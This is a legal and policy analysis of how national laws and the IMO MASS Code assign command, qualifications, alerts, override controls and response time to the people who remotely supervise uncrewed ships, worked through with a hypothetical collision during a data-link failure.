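Norway has allowed an uncrewed vessel into service without first creating a new legal role for the person in charge. Its Ship Safety and Security Act of 2007 gives the operating company the overall duty to ensure that a ship is built and run according to the rules, and gives the master separate duties. The Norwegian Maritime Authority works out, ship by ship, how a project can meet or depart from rules written for crewed ships. A 2020 circular, RSV 12-2020, sets out what applicants must submit, including a description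 of the intended operation and a risk analysis. The best-known result is the permit granted to Reach Remote 1 in 2025.

South Korea's Act on autonomous ships took effect on 3 January 2025, after the Cabinet approved its implementing decree on 24 December 2024, according to Breezeinflow's *South Korea Pioneers Legal Framework for Autonomous Ships*. Breezeinflow calls the Act the world's first legislation dedicated to autonomous ships, although France's ordinance dates from 2021. The Act allows the government to designate waters for these ships and to exempt approved projects from some of the ordinary rules.

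The Act seems to have done more to get ships tested than to define the people in charge of them. Asia Business Daily's *KMI Releases Study on Institutional Improvement Measures for Remote Operation of Ships* describes research that the Korea Maritime Institute, a government-funded body, released in July 2025, six months after the Act took effect. The institute proposed, among other things, defining remotely operated ships and establishing their legal status, so specialists evidently thought this basic work still had to be done.

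France's regime for autonomous ships is the best documented of the permit systems. An owner whose ship cannot obtain all the usual safety certificates may apply for an experimental authorisation, which is valid only in French territorial waters. The authorisation can cover technical tests, performance trials, public demonstrations or experimental operation, and it lasts two years at most, although the owner can renew it. The steps are as follows:

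1. The Central Safety Commission, an advisory body, examines the ship's plans and documents, and the minister responsible for the sea approves them, with conditions where necessary.
2. An inspection panel checks that the owner has met the conditions, examines the ship and the remote centre, and has the required tests carried out.
3. The head of the local ship safety centre issues the authorisation, and may add requirements or shorten it.
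4. The head of the centre can suspend it if the ship becomes a danger to people, property or the environment.

The Commission centrale de sécurité's *Projet de modification du décret n°84-810* (2023) explains that France chose permits because there were no international standards, nobody could yet write exhaustive technical rules, and most projects were experiments. The government intended to move autonomous ships into the ordinary system gradually. Now that the MASS Code exists, the lack of international standards is a weaker reason for keeping them out of that system.

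The Commission centrale de sécurité also describes remote centres as an extension of the ship ashore, which is why French inspectors have free access to them. Inspectors can rely on this access at a centre in Brest, but State A would still need State B's agreement to inspect the example ship's centre.

The main advantage of permits is that an official can set conditions to suit a particular ship. The authority might limit a ship with poor radar to daylight and require a second operator for a busy strait. Legislators could not foresee all such details, and a statute that listed them would soon be out of date.

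The weakness is that outsiders may not know those details. Suppose State A's permit for the example ship requires two operators on duty during any approach to port, and the specialist firm had only one on duty when the ship collided. This may be the most important fact in the case, yet the owner of the other vessel does not know the condition exists. If State A issued the permit to the Company, the specialist firm may not have received a full copy, and Moreau may never have seen it. The problem is more serious under the French system, which imposes a criminal penalty for breaching requirements written on an individual ship's authorisation.

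National permits also have territorial limits. The example ship could not have made its voyage under the French authorisation, which covers only French territorial waters. Under a broader permit from State A, the Company would probably still have to ask State C for access. Norwegian and British officials arranged access together before Reach Remote 1 visited Aberdeen, but the vessel was small, the crossing was short and the officials had a good working relationship. A cargo ship that calls at ten countries would need separate discussions with each one.

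### American crewing statutes

The United States already has a definition of "master" that could cover someone ashore. *International Law of the Shipmaster* quotes one statute that defines a master as "the individual having command of a vessel". The obstacle is the number of people the law requires and the way they must work, which title 46 of the US Code sets out for ships that the Coast Guard inspects:

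- Section 8101 bars a ship from operating without having in its service the crew listed on its certificate of inspection.
- Section 8301 generally requires an ocean-going motor ship of at least 1,000 gross tons to have a licensed master and three licensed mates, or two mates on a voyage of less than 400 miles.
- Section 8104 generally requires the officers and sailors of larger merchant ships to be divided into at least three watches at sea.

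The Coast Guard has some discretion over the crew listed on the certificate, but it cannot simply waive minimum numbers that Congress has set. An owner, charterer or managing operator that sails without the required crew is liable for a civil penalty of $10,000, before adjustment for inflation.

A lawyer for the Company might argue that people in a remote centre are "in the service" of the ship, and that its mates can stand their watches there. This reading is reasonable, although Congress plainly had people aboard in mind. Even if a court accepted it, each ship would still need its own master and three mates, and the Company would save little by moving them ashore. An owner who wanted four officers to supervise five ships would need an exemption or a new statute. In 2022 Congress authorised a pilot programme for remotely controlled or autonomous vessels that recover spacecraft components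 at sea, but the programme is too narrow to cover cargo ships.

If State A had the American statutes, the example ship probably could not have sailed lawfully. Suppose it sailed anyway and the collision case reached an American court. Under *The Pennsylvania*, an 1873 Supreme Court decision, a ship that was breaking a rule meant to prevent collisions must prove that the breach could not have caused the accident. The Company would have to show that a watch aboard could have made no difference, which would be nearly impossible if a sailor on the bridge might have seen the other vessel. The court might then spend little time on the handover between Lind and Moreau, the design of the consoles or the quality of the software. These statutes do give everyone a clear answer before the ship leaves port, unlike a stretched definition or an unpublished permit.

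### The six countries compared

The table gives the main rules as they would matter to a remote supervisor. The French entries follow the draft decree.

| Country and rule | Person or body named | That person's duty | Owner's or company's duty | Sanction | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Merchant Shipping Act 1995 | Master, meaning anyone with command or charge except a pilot | Help the other ship after a collision | Take all reasonable steps to operate the ship safely | Fine or up to two years in prison | Yes |
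| France: maritime drones | Drone captain and drone operator | Operators monitor the track and stay able to change it; the captain commands | Register the drone; ensure that operators have a certificate and training | Fifth-class fine for operating without either | Yes; certificate due from late 2025 |
| France: autonomous ships | Remote operator | Hold the required qualifications | Obtain an experimental authorisation and follow its conditions | Criminal penalty for breaching conditions; suspension or withdrawal | Yes, in French territorial waters |
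| Russia: Federal Law No. 294 | External crew and the organisation that runs the ship | Crew must be certified | An organisation acting for owners must be certified, staff the crew and maintain communications | No right to run ships for owners without a certificate | Yes; detailed rules expire in September 2030 |
| Norway: Ship Safety and Security Act 2007 | Company and master | Master's ordinary duties, adapted to the ship | Ensure that the ship is built and run according to the rules and its permit | Administrative fines or criminal penalties | Yes |
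| South Korea: autonomous ship Act | Depends on the approved project | Depends on the approval and the remaining ordinary rules | Obtain approval for any exemption | Depends on the rule breached | Yes, since January 2025 |
| United States: title 46, US Code | Licensed master, mates and crew | Keep watches at sea | Have the required crew in the ship's service | Civil penalty of $10,000, before inflation | Yes |

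Only the drone operator in the table has a duty that the law describes as watching over software. In the other systems, the supervisor has to work out that duty from a master's general responsibilities, a training requirement or a permit. The sanctions also tend to concern whether the owner has the right papers and staff. It would be much easier for a prosecutor to prove that an operator had no certificate than that a certified operator had watched the screens badly.

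### A workable rule for State A

State A could combine techniques by keeping the word "master", which other countries and the treaties already recognise, and borrowing the French description of what an operator does while software is steering. Its statute could define the master of an uncrewed ship as the one person recorded in the ship's log as having accepted command, wherever that person is. At 02:04 that would be Lind. Lind would still lack a working console, but a court could not find that the ship had two masters or none.

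State A would then need to review every duty in its existing law that begins "the master shall", because this is the only reliable way to find duties that nobody can perform from shore. Moreau can keep some duties, such as reporting a collision. The Company should take over those that need a person or equipment at the scene, such as sending someone out to survivors. A few duties make no sense on an empty ship, and legislators can suspend them until people come aboard.

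State A would still need permits for details such as weather limits and the number of operators on duty, but it could make them less secret by publishing a summary of each one. The MASS Code already calls for a record to accompany each ship's safety certificate, and State A could build on that. According to Stephenson Harwood, this record includes the ship's intended operation, a summary of who does which tasks and a list of its approved centres. A company might object that publication would reveal commercial secrets or help an attacker. State A could therefore withhold technical details of the data link, but it has no good reason to withhold the name of the firm in charge or the minimum number of operators.

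State A should also require the specialist firm to accept the permit's conditions in writing and to give each master a copy before the master first takes command. Moreau would then at least have known that the approach to State C needed two operators, and could have refused command with only one.

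## What qualifications a remote supervisor must hold

A permit that requires two operators for the approach to State C achieves little if neither can handle the ship. Certificates are the usual safeguard. Under STCW, the convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, officers earn them through courses, examinations and long periods at sea. To command a conventional ship as large as the one in the example, Captain Moreau would normally need three years' service as a ship's officer, or two if one was as chief mate. The MASS Code extends this approach to people working ashore but leaves flag States a good deal of freedom.

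### What the Code asks for

Under paragraphs 14.2.2.1 and 14.4.2 of IMO's Code, remote operators should be qualified at least to the level STCW requires. They should also be trained in remote operation, be evaluated on what they have learned, and get to know their ship and centre when they join. A master who commands from a centre without touching the controls may fall outside the definition of a remote operator, but paragraph 14.2.1.7 still covers such a master by calling for everyone on the manning document to be qualified.

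Two other paragraphs are less strict. Under 14.1.2, a flag State "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for jobs in a centre. Under 14.1.3, it "may" treat the centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, or as part of its machinery space. This legal fiction lets a State apply STCW's shipboard watchkeeping rules in an office.

The firm and loose provisions are compatible because different qualifications can meet the same level. State A could require every operator to hold a full STCW certificate, or it could accept naval training or its own course as equivalent. State A might therefore accept Moreau's staff as qualified while State C does not.

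The fiction met an objection at the Maritime Safety Committee's session in May 2026. According to IMO's report, the objection was that nobody yet had enough experience of how these centres perform to decide whether one could count as part of the bridge, and that the evidence should come from the experience-building phase. The working group kept both "may" provisions anyway. The committee also agreed on a three-step plan for training, certification and watchkeeping: high-level provisions in the voluntary Code, then guidance during the experience-building phase, then mandatory standards in "an appropriate IMO instrument". It did not name the instrument or set a date for the last step.

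The objection has some merit, since STCW's watchkeeping rules assume an officer who can look out of a window. But a State that rejects the fiction still needs watchkeeping rules for the centre, and the Code has only general ones. Letting each State choose will at least produce evidence about both approaches, but some flag States may attract business by accepting the cheapest training.

### Three schemes compared

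The most detailed official scheme is a pilot that the UK published in June 2025. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) requires an operator to hold an ordinary maritime certificate and a new certificate of proficiency in remote operation. The ordinary certificate can be a merchant officer's, a workboat skipper's or a fishing skipper's, and it determines which vessels the holder may operate and where.

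The new certificate has two levels. An operator at the operational level keeps the navigational watch, while one at the management level also runs the centre's operations and coordinates the response to emergencies. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) sets out the route between them:

1. A course of at least 40 hours leads to the operational certificate.
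2. The operator then keeps watch at a centre for at least 120 hours, spread over at least 15 days, and completes a book of training tasks.
3. A second course of at least 40 hours leads to the management certificate.

An experienced officer could reach the management level in as little as about five working weeks. To keep the certificate valid, the officer must work as a remote operator for 400 hours over at least 50 days in five years, and take a refresher course. By comparison, officers usually renew an STCW certificate by spending twelve months at sea in five years.

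The scheme is still small. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Generic MASS Remote Operator Training Course* (2026), a list dated 30 April, names three approved providers. One is a Royal Navy squadron whose course is closed to the public. The other two, Fugro and SeaBot Maritime, are in Plymouth.

The new certificate is not yet compulsory, and an earlier notice, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* (2024), remains in force for uncrewed vessels under the UK's Workboat Code. It requires operators to hold the certificates they would need on a crewed workboat and to train in remote operation, cyber security, the company's procedures, and the particular centre and vessel. An annex lists topics for the remote training, from camera systems to search and rescue, but sets no minimum hours or examination. The owner must find and fix any gaps in an operator's knowledge. This lets owners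 fit the training closely to their own boats, but it also means that the firm that needs an operator decides whether that person is ready.

The third scheme, CMOROC, is a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), an EU body. According to EMSA's *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, the researchers held workshops and interviews with more than 40 experts and analysed three kinds of voyage: a one-hour ferry crossing, a short trip by a small container ship and a long passage by a bulk carrier. *CMOROC Appendix E* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023) lists the resulting competences for navigators, engineers and system administrators. Each competence has a number for its depth, typically 2 for explaining how something works and 5 for evaluating or optimising it.

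| | UK pilot framework | MGN 703 | CMOROC competence tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Pilot, not yet compulsory | Official notice in force | Research, with no legal force |
| Vessels | Uncrewed, under 24 metres and 500 gross tonnage | Uncrewed, under the Workboat Code | 30 metres or longer, with or without a crew |
| Roles | Remote operators at two levels | Remote operators, including the master | Navigators and engineers at two levels, and system administrators |
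| Minimum training | 40 hours for the operational level; a further 120 hours' service and 40-hour course for management | No set hours | No set hours |
| Testing | Assessments on each course, and supervised tasks at work | Owner decides | No set test |
| Staying current | 400 hours in five years and a refresher course | Refresher training as needed | No set rule |

The example ship is far too large for either British scheme. CMOROC covers ships that large, and its engineering tables would be useful for a vessel with a large, unstaffed engine room, but no regulator has to follow them. State A could use CMOROC's list of jobs and skills and the British pilot's hours, courses and assessments.

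System administrators would still be hard to fit into these rules. Someone who reroutes the ship's data link from the centre arguably operates one of the ship's functions, which would make them a remote operator under the Code. They should then be qualified to at least STCW's level, but STCW was written for ships' officers and ratings and doesn't cover that job. The nearest equivalent is the electro-technical officer, who maintains electrical and control systems on board.

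### Training for a lost link

If the data link fails as the example ship nears State C, the operator has to notice, try the backup link, tell Moreau, estimate where the ship is and warn the coastguard. Meanwhile, the ship should enter its fallback state (a "safe state" in the British documents).

The operational volume of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables* divides handling a degraded or failed link into separate skills. Candidates must start the right procedure when the link degrades or fails, explain what to do if the failure continues, and put the vessel into a safe state and recover it. The management volume adds manoeuvring with a poor link and coordinating the engineers and support teams. Any simulator on the course must be able to reproduce a degraded link, and instructors must have a pass-or-fail criterion and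 a time limit for each practical test.

However, under the tables, evidence can come from "one or more" of four sources: an approved course, simulator training, practical training or an examination. A written exam could therefore be enough for this skill. The operator must also deal with connectivity problems during the period of supervised work, but for a sustained loss of connection they only have to explain what to do. Someone could therefore pass every stage without ever having experienced a sustained loss, even in a simulator.

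The training descriptor includes a sample checklist for a total loss of control. One step is to manoeuvre the vessel away from hazards, which the operator may no longer be able to do. The agency offers the list only as generic guidance. An instructor could ask trainees which steps would still be possible.

Under MGN 703, training should cover the plans for a lost link, the action to take and the recovery of the vessel. The owner chooses how to teach and test this. A company could say it had considered the annex whether it cut the link without warning during a drill or gave a half-hour talk.

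In Jung and colleagues' tables, a navigator should be able to monitor satellite and cellular networks, identify malfunctions and start an immediate remote response. The navigator should also be able to take manual control "in all situations", though a lost link would prevent this. The table for operational-level navigators has no separate entry for losing the link, and it leaves the choice of test to the course designer.

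A better test would use the British simulator without the warning. Partway through an ordinary exercise, the instructor would cut the link while the ship was in traffic, measure how long the trainee took to notice, and compare the trainee's estimate of the ship's position with its true position. The instructor would then restore the link with a picture several seconds out of date, to see whether the trainee checked the picture before giving an order.

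### Time at sea

All three British routes to qualifying as a remote operator, through merchant ships, workboats or fishing vessels, begin with a seagoing career. The argument for requiring this is that experience matters most when the screens show an incomplete picture. An officer who has worked near fishing boats expects one to turn suddenly while hauling its nets. Under MGN 703, operators learn how cameras distort depth and how displays affect their judgement of a ship's motion. A newcomer would have to rely on the instructor to explain what the display leaves out, which a former officer can judge from memories of being aboard.

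On the other hand, much of a seagoing career has little to do with remote supervision. Years of inspecting lifeboats and supervising mooring ropes do not teach an officer to steer by a delayed picture or ration bandwidth. Some habits learned at sea may even do harm. For example, an officer who is used to feeling engine trouble through the deck may be slow to check a vibration sensor. Requiring sea time also excludes people who could do the job but cannot leave home for months. If crews shrink, there will also be fewer jobs at sea in which to gain the experience.

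Paragraph 14.5.1 of the Code eases only part of this problem. It lets a flag State count remote work as sea service when people who work in a centre renew their certificates, as the UK already does, but it does not help a newcomer get a first certificate. Under this provision, Captain Lind could also spend 15 years at a console, renew a master's certificate each time it expired, and then take command of a conventional ship with 20 people aboard. State A should mark a certificate renewed this way as valid only for remote work until its holder has spent a refresher period at sea.

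For now, sea time seems a reasonable requirement for masters and for operators who handle a ship in traffic, because a mistake there could kill people on other vessels. It is hard to justify for a system administrator. IMO could collect evidence on how much sea time is enough by having centres record each operator's sea service in their reports of near misses. If operators with six months at sea did as well as those with six years, the requirement could be lowered.

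### Whether the supervisor is a seafarer

A person can hold a master's certificate without legally being a seafarer. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, the main treaty on seafarers' working conditions, defines seafarers as people who work on board a ship. The UK's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 does not rule out a master ashore, but its definition of "seaman" refers to people employed on board. A remote supervisor could therefore be the master of a British ship that has no seamen. France avoids this by extending its seafarers' regulations to remote staff.

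An operator who gains seafarer status might end up with a longer working week. STCW requires at least 10 hours' rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days, so an officer can lawfully work 91 hours in a week. Britain's Working Time Regulations, which cover most workers ashore, limit the average week to 48 hours, although workers can agree to exceed it. They also generally provide 11 hours' uninterrupted rest a day.

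MGN 703 directs owners to the Working Time Regulations and the rules on working at screens, as well as to guidance on seafarers' fatigue. The agency therefore seems to regard operators largely as shore workers, although the notice does not settle their status. Some of the notice's advice suits the work better than either set of limits. It tells owners to consider breaks with fresh air and daylight, overlapping watches, and the light both where the operator sits and around the ship, since an operator in a bright office may be watching a ship in the dark.

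Seafarers have protections that office workers lack. If the specialist firm went bankrupt owing Moreau three months' pay, Moreau could in many countries claim the wages against the ship itself if classed as a seafarer, but would generally have to claim against the firm if classed as an office worker. Seafarers also have rights to medical care and travel home at the shipowner's expense, although the right to travel home means little to a remote supervisor who goes home after every shift.

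Whether operators count as seafarers can also determine which country's law applies. If they are seafarers, a centre that supervises ships under five flags might have to follow five sets of rules on rest. If they are shore workers, State B's employment law covers everyone in the centre. Paragraph 14.2.1.9 of the Code says manning levels should allow for enough rest, but this provision is voluntary and does not give a tired operator a right to stop work. States A and B would do better to agree on each protection separately than to argue over the word "seafarer". For instance, they could apply State B's rules on working hours to everyone in the centre and extend the seafarer's wage claim to remote staff.

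### When a certificate is only paper

An operator can hold every certificate and still be unsuited to a particular console, because certificates are general and a software update can change a console's layout overnight. An operator's 400 hours of service may all have been quiet nights in open water, which offer little practice with difficult situations. The employer who writes a testimonial may also be short of staff, and so have a reason to approve an operator who isn't ready.

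The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Training Record Book* (2025) does not allow supervisors to sign off tasks in a block, and only those with a management-level certificate may sign them at all. The master countersigns each section, and hours that the master has not verified do not count. These safeguards could be difficult for a new centre to follow, because perhaps nobody there has the management certificate yet. A manager there would be tempted to get a signature from someone who had not watched the work.

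An auditor who checks only that the signatures are present will miss this. Comparing the paper records with the machines' own records is more useful. Suppose the record book shows that an operator practised responding to a lost link at 14:00 on 3 March, but the ship's log shows an unbroken connection that day and the simulator has no recording of an exercise. The auditor should then ask what the supervisor saw. Hours of service should also match the log-ins at the console, and training on the ship's systems should be more recent than the last major software update. A course that has never failed anyone also deserves a closer look.

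The auditor can then choose an operator from that day's shift and ask them to run a lost-link exercise on the simulator. State A's surveyors already have to visit the centre to certify it, so the exercise would add perhaps an hour. If the operator cannot complete it, the surveyors should, before the next ship sails, check the colleagues who trained with the same instructor.

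## What information, time and controls the supervisor must have

An operator who passes a lost-link exercise can still fail with a real ship if the screens show too little or the ship does not respond. Under section 8.7 of IMO's Code, operators should therefore have "ample time and sufficient information" to grasp the situation, assume responsibility and take control (8.7.4). They should also be able to understand, check and override the software.

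Under paragraph 8.7.3, the master should have "the means to intervene when necessary", and a control that nobody has time to use is hardly a means to intervene. But 8.7.4 mentions crew and remote operators and not the master, so a lawyer for the Company might make the weak argument that the Company owed Captain Moreau working controls but no time to use them. State A could rule out this argument by adding the master to 8.7.4 when it writes the Code into its own law.

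Section 8.7 applies to every ship under the Code. But the detailed provisions on the data link, the centre and overriding the navigation system are in Part III, and a flag State can waive any chapter of that part. The standard text of the model certificate for a centre states that the centre meets the chapters on the link and on remote operations. The navigation chapter, which contains the override provision, has only a box to tick "if applicable". State A could therefore certify Moreau's centre without testing the override against the detailed standard.

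### The operational envelope and the fallback state

The operational envelope covers the ship as a whole. Each autonomous or remotely operated system also has its own operational design domain, the range of conditions in which that system works as intended. If fog blocks a camera's view but the radar still tracks the traffic, the camera is outside its domain while the ship may still be inside its envelope. The Code calls this a degraded state, and the ship may keep sailing. If the radar then fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a fallback state. If the fallback state can't handle the situation, contingency plans apply.

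Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, each system should be able to detect whether it is within its own domain. No equivalent provision covers the ship as a whole, although operators should be able to know when conditions leave the envelope (18.2.4). Fog, a slow data link and heavy traffic may each be tolerable alone but dangerous together, and no single system will report that danger. The envelope should therefore list such combinations.

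It should also set limits for each mode of operation, because the supervisor's task can change during a voyage. Under DNV's *AROS class notation*, a scheme from a company that classifies ships, the software may be limited to advising on navigation in one part of a voyage but navigate under supervision in another. The supervisor needs to know which mode applies before deciding whether to leave the console.

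Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, proposed an operational envelope that did not depend on a particular sea area, so that an owner could move a ship without a costly new approval. IMO's version includes the sea area, its network coverage and its traffic. This makes approvals harder to transfer between sea areas, but a supervisor who depends on a data link needs that link to work off State C as well as off State A.

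The Code does not list acceptable fallback states. The example ship might slow down while its software continues to avoid traffic, or leave a channel and anchor. Paragraph 23.2.5 calls for anchoring gear that can work remotely or automatically in a fallback state. Stopping can be unsafe because a ship stopped in a traffic lane is an obstacle. IMO's manoeuvring standards also allow a ship to travel up to 15 times its own length before stopping with its engines full astern, or about two kilometres for a 140-metre ship.

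An earlier study for EMSA used the term "minimum risk condition", which is more accurate than the British "safe state". Under the Code, a fallback state should not create an intolerable risk. Designers should assess the risks of each fallback state in advance and be able to test how the ship enters and leaves it. If the assessment shows a need, the ship should always have more than one independent fallback state available.

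There is little experience of remotely supervising large cargo ships with nobody aboard. According to Kongsberg's *The first electric autonomous ship ever*, a centre in Horten monitors the container ship Yara Birkeland, but the ship still had people on its bridge at all times. They could take the controls if its software failed.

### Software, alerts and controls

Under paragraph 10.7, the software should give operators accurate and timely information, let them check its performance at any time, and let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk. It should also confirm their actions where necessary. An operator who orders a turn needs to know whether the ship has received the order.

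Alerts should explain the consequences of a problem well enough for the operator to choose a response. Where practicable, one situation should produce one alert. Only the station of the operator in charge should be able to acknowledge or silence it, although other stations may display it. Under paragraph 13.3.9, the master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. So if State A lets masters be on call at home, the alerts have to reach them there. For fires, the Code adds a second alarm if nobody acknowledges the first. For other alerts, it relies on IMO's existing standards for ships' bridges.

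The override for the navigation system should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it controls (16.5). A stop button that relies on the navigation computer will fail if that computer freezes.

The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure (17.2.5). If capacity falls anyway, the link should send the most important data first, in an order fixed beforehand. The Company would probably put steering orders and radar tracks ahead of video. Operators should be able to see the state of the link and which systems they can control.

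*Inside the MASS Code*, a commentary by Shahbakhsh, distinguishes monitoring a function remotely from controlling it remotely. A centre might have screens showing the ship's engine, rudder and radar, but only one console that can change the course. If nobody is at that console, the people watching the screens can see what the ship is doing but can't change its course.

### A link failure near other traffic

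Suppose the example ship is approaching State C at 12 knots, with Moreau in command and an operator at the console. A ferry is closing from starboard. The software has wrongly classed it as an overtaking vessel, which would have to keep clear. The two ships are crossing, so the example ship must give way and start turning by 05:04. The times below are invented.

| Time | Event | What the Code calls for | What a merely formal arrangement would lack |
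|---|---|---|---|
| 05:00:00 | Heavy rain weakens both satellite links | Monitoring of the link, with the most important data first (17.2.7, 17.2.9) | An order of priority, so video crowds out the radar tracks |
| 05:00:10 | The console raises an alert | A clear alert for the operator and Moreau (13.3) | An alert to Moreau, or a way to pick this one out of twenty |
| 05:00:15 | The operator checks the ferry | Accurate information about what the software is doing, and explainable decisions (10.4, 10.7) | The software's reason for holding course; a green light says only "collision avoidance active" |
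| 05:01:00 | Both links fail | Protection against events that disable several systems at once (7.9) | A backup that does not depend on satellites |
| 05:01:10 | The operator orders a turn | An immediate, independent override (16.5) and confirmation where necessary (10.7) | Any sign that the order has not arrived |
| 05:01:30 | After 30 seconds of silence, the ship enters its fallback state | A tested response that avoids harm to other ships (8.4) | A response suited to traffic; the ship stops in the ferry's path |

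Two satellite links can meet the single-failure provision because either could carry the data if the other broke down. However, the ship could still lose contact if rain weakened both. Coastal radio or a mobile network might have preserved some contact in this case, although no design can rule out losing it completely.

Paragraph 16.5 calls for an override that is independent of the navigation system, but an override in Moreau's centre still depends on the data link. The Company could install a button that meets the paragraph's wording but doesn't work at 05:01:10, when the link is down. With nobody aboard, the ship can then act only on instructions it already has, so the people who designed and approved its fallback response have more influence over it than its master does.

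An operator who presses the override sooner, at 05:00:59, might leave neither the software nor the operator steering. The ship could switch off its autonomous steering just before the link fails and never receive the order to turn. Under paragraph 18.2.5, control should not be lost when operation is transferred, so the designer should make the software resume control or start the fallback response if the ship loses contact with the centre. Testing the override and the link on separate days would not reveal this fault.

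The centre also needs to know what the ship is doing after 05:01:30. Under paragraph 8.4.5, the ship should be able to notify the operators when it enters a fallback state, but it cannot do so while the link is down. The console should instead show what the ship has been programmed to do after 30 seconds without contact, clearly marked as a prediction. If it keeps displaying the last normal picture, the operator may assume that nothing has changed. With the prediction, Moreau can telephone State C's traffic service and ask it to warn the ferry that the ship is about to slow down.

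### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

Leite Neves da Luz considers the capability gap a more precise description of the danger under the Code than the "responsibility gap", a common fear that nobody will answer for what an autonomous system's software did. Leite Neves da Luz divides what the master needs into four dimensions, each of which applies to the link failure.

A master needs accurate and intelligible information about the ship, its surroundings and the basis for the software's decisions, which a green indicator light does not provide. The master also needs time to intervene while it would still help, and slow data or a badly designed screen can use up that time. Lines of authority between the master, operators, Company and centre must be clear, so that the operator does not have to ring a manager before ordering a turn. There must also be enough evidence for investigators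 to establish afterwards what happened and whether anyone could realistically have intervened.

These questions are useful but do not quite cover the failure at 05:01:10, so working controls deserve their own heading. The operator understood the situation, had authority to act and had almost three minutes left, and the centre's log recorded everything, but the order did not reach the ship. Leite Neves da Luz discusses the override under time, but more time would not have helped this operator.

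Masters have always had imperfect control. Steering gear fails on conventional ships too, and their masters are still considered to be in command. A conventional ship is a suitable comparison because the Code aims for the level of safety expected of one. A master aboard the example ship could have looked at the ferry and ordered a sailor to turn the wheel. Moreau could do neither, so the fallback state needs to compensate for the missing safeguards.

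The gap also affects State A's duty under article 94 to control its ships effectively. Leite Neves da Luz suggests that a flag State can use the Code's provisions on approval, connectivity and override to show that it still has this control when the master is moved ashore. Following a voluntary code does not prove that State A has met its treaty duty. But State A will find it hard to argue that its control was effective if it approves a ship without asking whether the master can direct that ship.

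### How much time is "ample"

The Code gives no figure for "ample time", so one State could accept giving the operator 30 seconds and another could insist on five minutes. Similarly, the Code's guidance on describing a ship's limits suggests a limit of "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" and leaves the applicant to supply X. In *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis expects flag States and the classification societies they authorise to continue assessing projects case by case, and lists human intervention, connectivity and fallback arrangements among the questions that remain open.

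Rødseth and colleagues offer a way to calculate the time needed. They compare two quantities in a given situation:

- The maximum response time, *T*<sub>MR</sub>, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act.
- The response deadline, *T*<sub>DL</sub>, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help.

The arrangement is safe if the deadline for a human response (*T*<sub>DL</sub>) is longer than the maximum time the person needs to respond (*T*<sub>MR</sub>). As rough illustrations of *T*<sub>MR</sub>, Rødseth and colleagues use one minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task, and 20 minutes for someone who is asleep. Even people already in the control room may need 20 seconds or more, according to studies cited in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*.

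In the example, the operator was ready to act 60 seconds after the alert. If the automation could have kept the ship safe until the last moment for turning, the deadline was 230 seconds after the alert. On that assumption, the arrangement satisfies the formula with 170 seconds to spare, yet the operator could not turn the ship because the link failed after 50 seconds. The formula does not account for whether the ship will receive the order. A remote supervisor's response time must therefore also be shorter than the time the link stays reliable after it starts to degrade. If nobody can estimate that time, the fallback response must be safe without the operator's help.

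The calculation also assumes that the software will alert the operator whenever it needs help. In the example, the software had misjudged the ferry and raised no alert about it. Rain triggered the alert, and the operator noticed the mistake by luck. When assessors judge a safeguard using EMSA's RBAT, a risk-assessment method to which the Code refers, they choose between active and passive human supervision. State A should ask the Company which kind its operators provide, because an operator who waits for alerts cannot serve as a safeguard against mistakes that the software does not detect.

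### Software that nobody can fully explain

To notice such mistakes, the operator has to understand what the software is doing. Under paragraph 10.4, software should be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". If the ship uses a neural network, a system that learns from examples, to recognise other vessels, the network's developers may be unable to explain exactly why it classed the ferry as overtaking. A strict reading of the paragraph could exclude much of the software that makes autonomous navigation possible.

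Leite Neves da Luz proposes a functional reading, under which the software must give people enough information to judge whether a result is reliable in the conditions the system was designed for, but does not have to explain every step of the calculation. This suits the operator, who has a minute to decide and no use for millions of numerical weights. A display reading "ferry overtaking, bearing uncertain" would be enough to prompt the operator to check the radar again.

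The functional reading also has a risk, because a display can give a plausible reason that had little to do with the software's decision. State A should therefore test the display on people. The Company could run simulated encounters, some with deliberate errors in the software's judgement, and count how many of those errors the operators catch. If the operators accept most of them, the explanations are not good enough, even if they look clear.

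### Whether the rules need numbers

Supporters of the Code have a good reply to the complaint about missing figures, which is that the Code is goal-based and so leaves the method open. Liam Talbot, writing for IMarEST, notes that safe limits and fallbacks are harder to settle for a harbour tug among crewed traffic than for a coastal survey vessel, but thinks a goal-based code should leave such questions to industry, regulators and engineers. Talbot's co-chair at the institute, Panos Stavrakakis, warns in IMarEST's *MASS Code* that prescriptive rules can obstruct safety as well as efficiency.

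A single legal minimum for the time a supervisor has to respond would work badly, because two minutes might be generous in mid-ocean and far too short in a strait. Companies would also be tempted to design for the minimum, even where their ship needed more.

But under the principles in IMO's *Goal-based standards*, such rules should be verifiable and specific enough to avoid differing interpretations. "Ample time" does not meet that test. The drafters may have an excuse, because the Code's preamble applies IMO's detailed guidelines for goal-based standards only to Part III, and 8.7.4 is in Part II. That does not help an official who has to decide whether 40 seconds is enough.

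State A can require a number for each ship without setting a universal one. The Company would state the operator's response time and the automation's deadline for every part of the voyage, explain how it had measured them, and accept them as conditions of approval. The figures could go in the ship's record, which already has space for its operating limits and fallback states. If several flag States used the same method, they could compare results during the experience-building phase. A shared method would also reduce the fragmentation Talbot fears if every operator and regulator interprets the Code separately.

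### A checklist for the approving official

The official can carry out many of the necessary checks before the ship receives its full certificate. Under the Code, State A may issue provisional certificates for a limited period and area while full-scale tests take place. Simulations can support these tests but should not replace them. Remote operators should take part in realistic trials, and the Company should not send only its best operator.

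For each answer, the official should record who supplied the evidence and who accepted it. If the ship fails a check, State A may be able to narrow the envelope instead of refusing approval. For example, it could exclude a busy strait until the Company adds another link.

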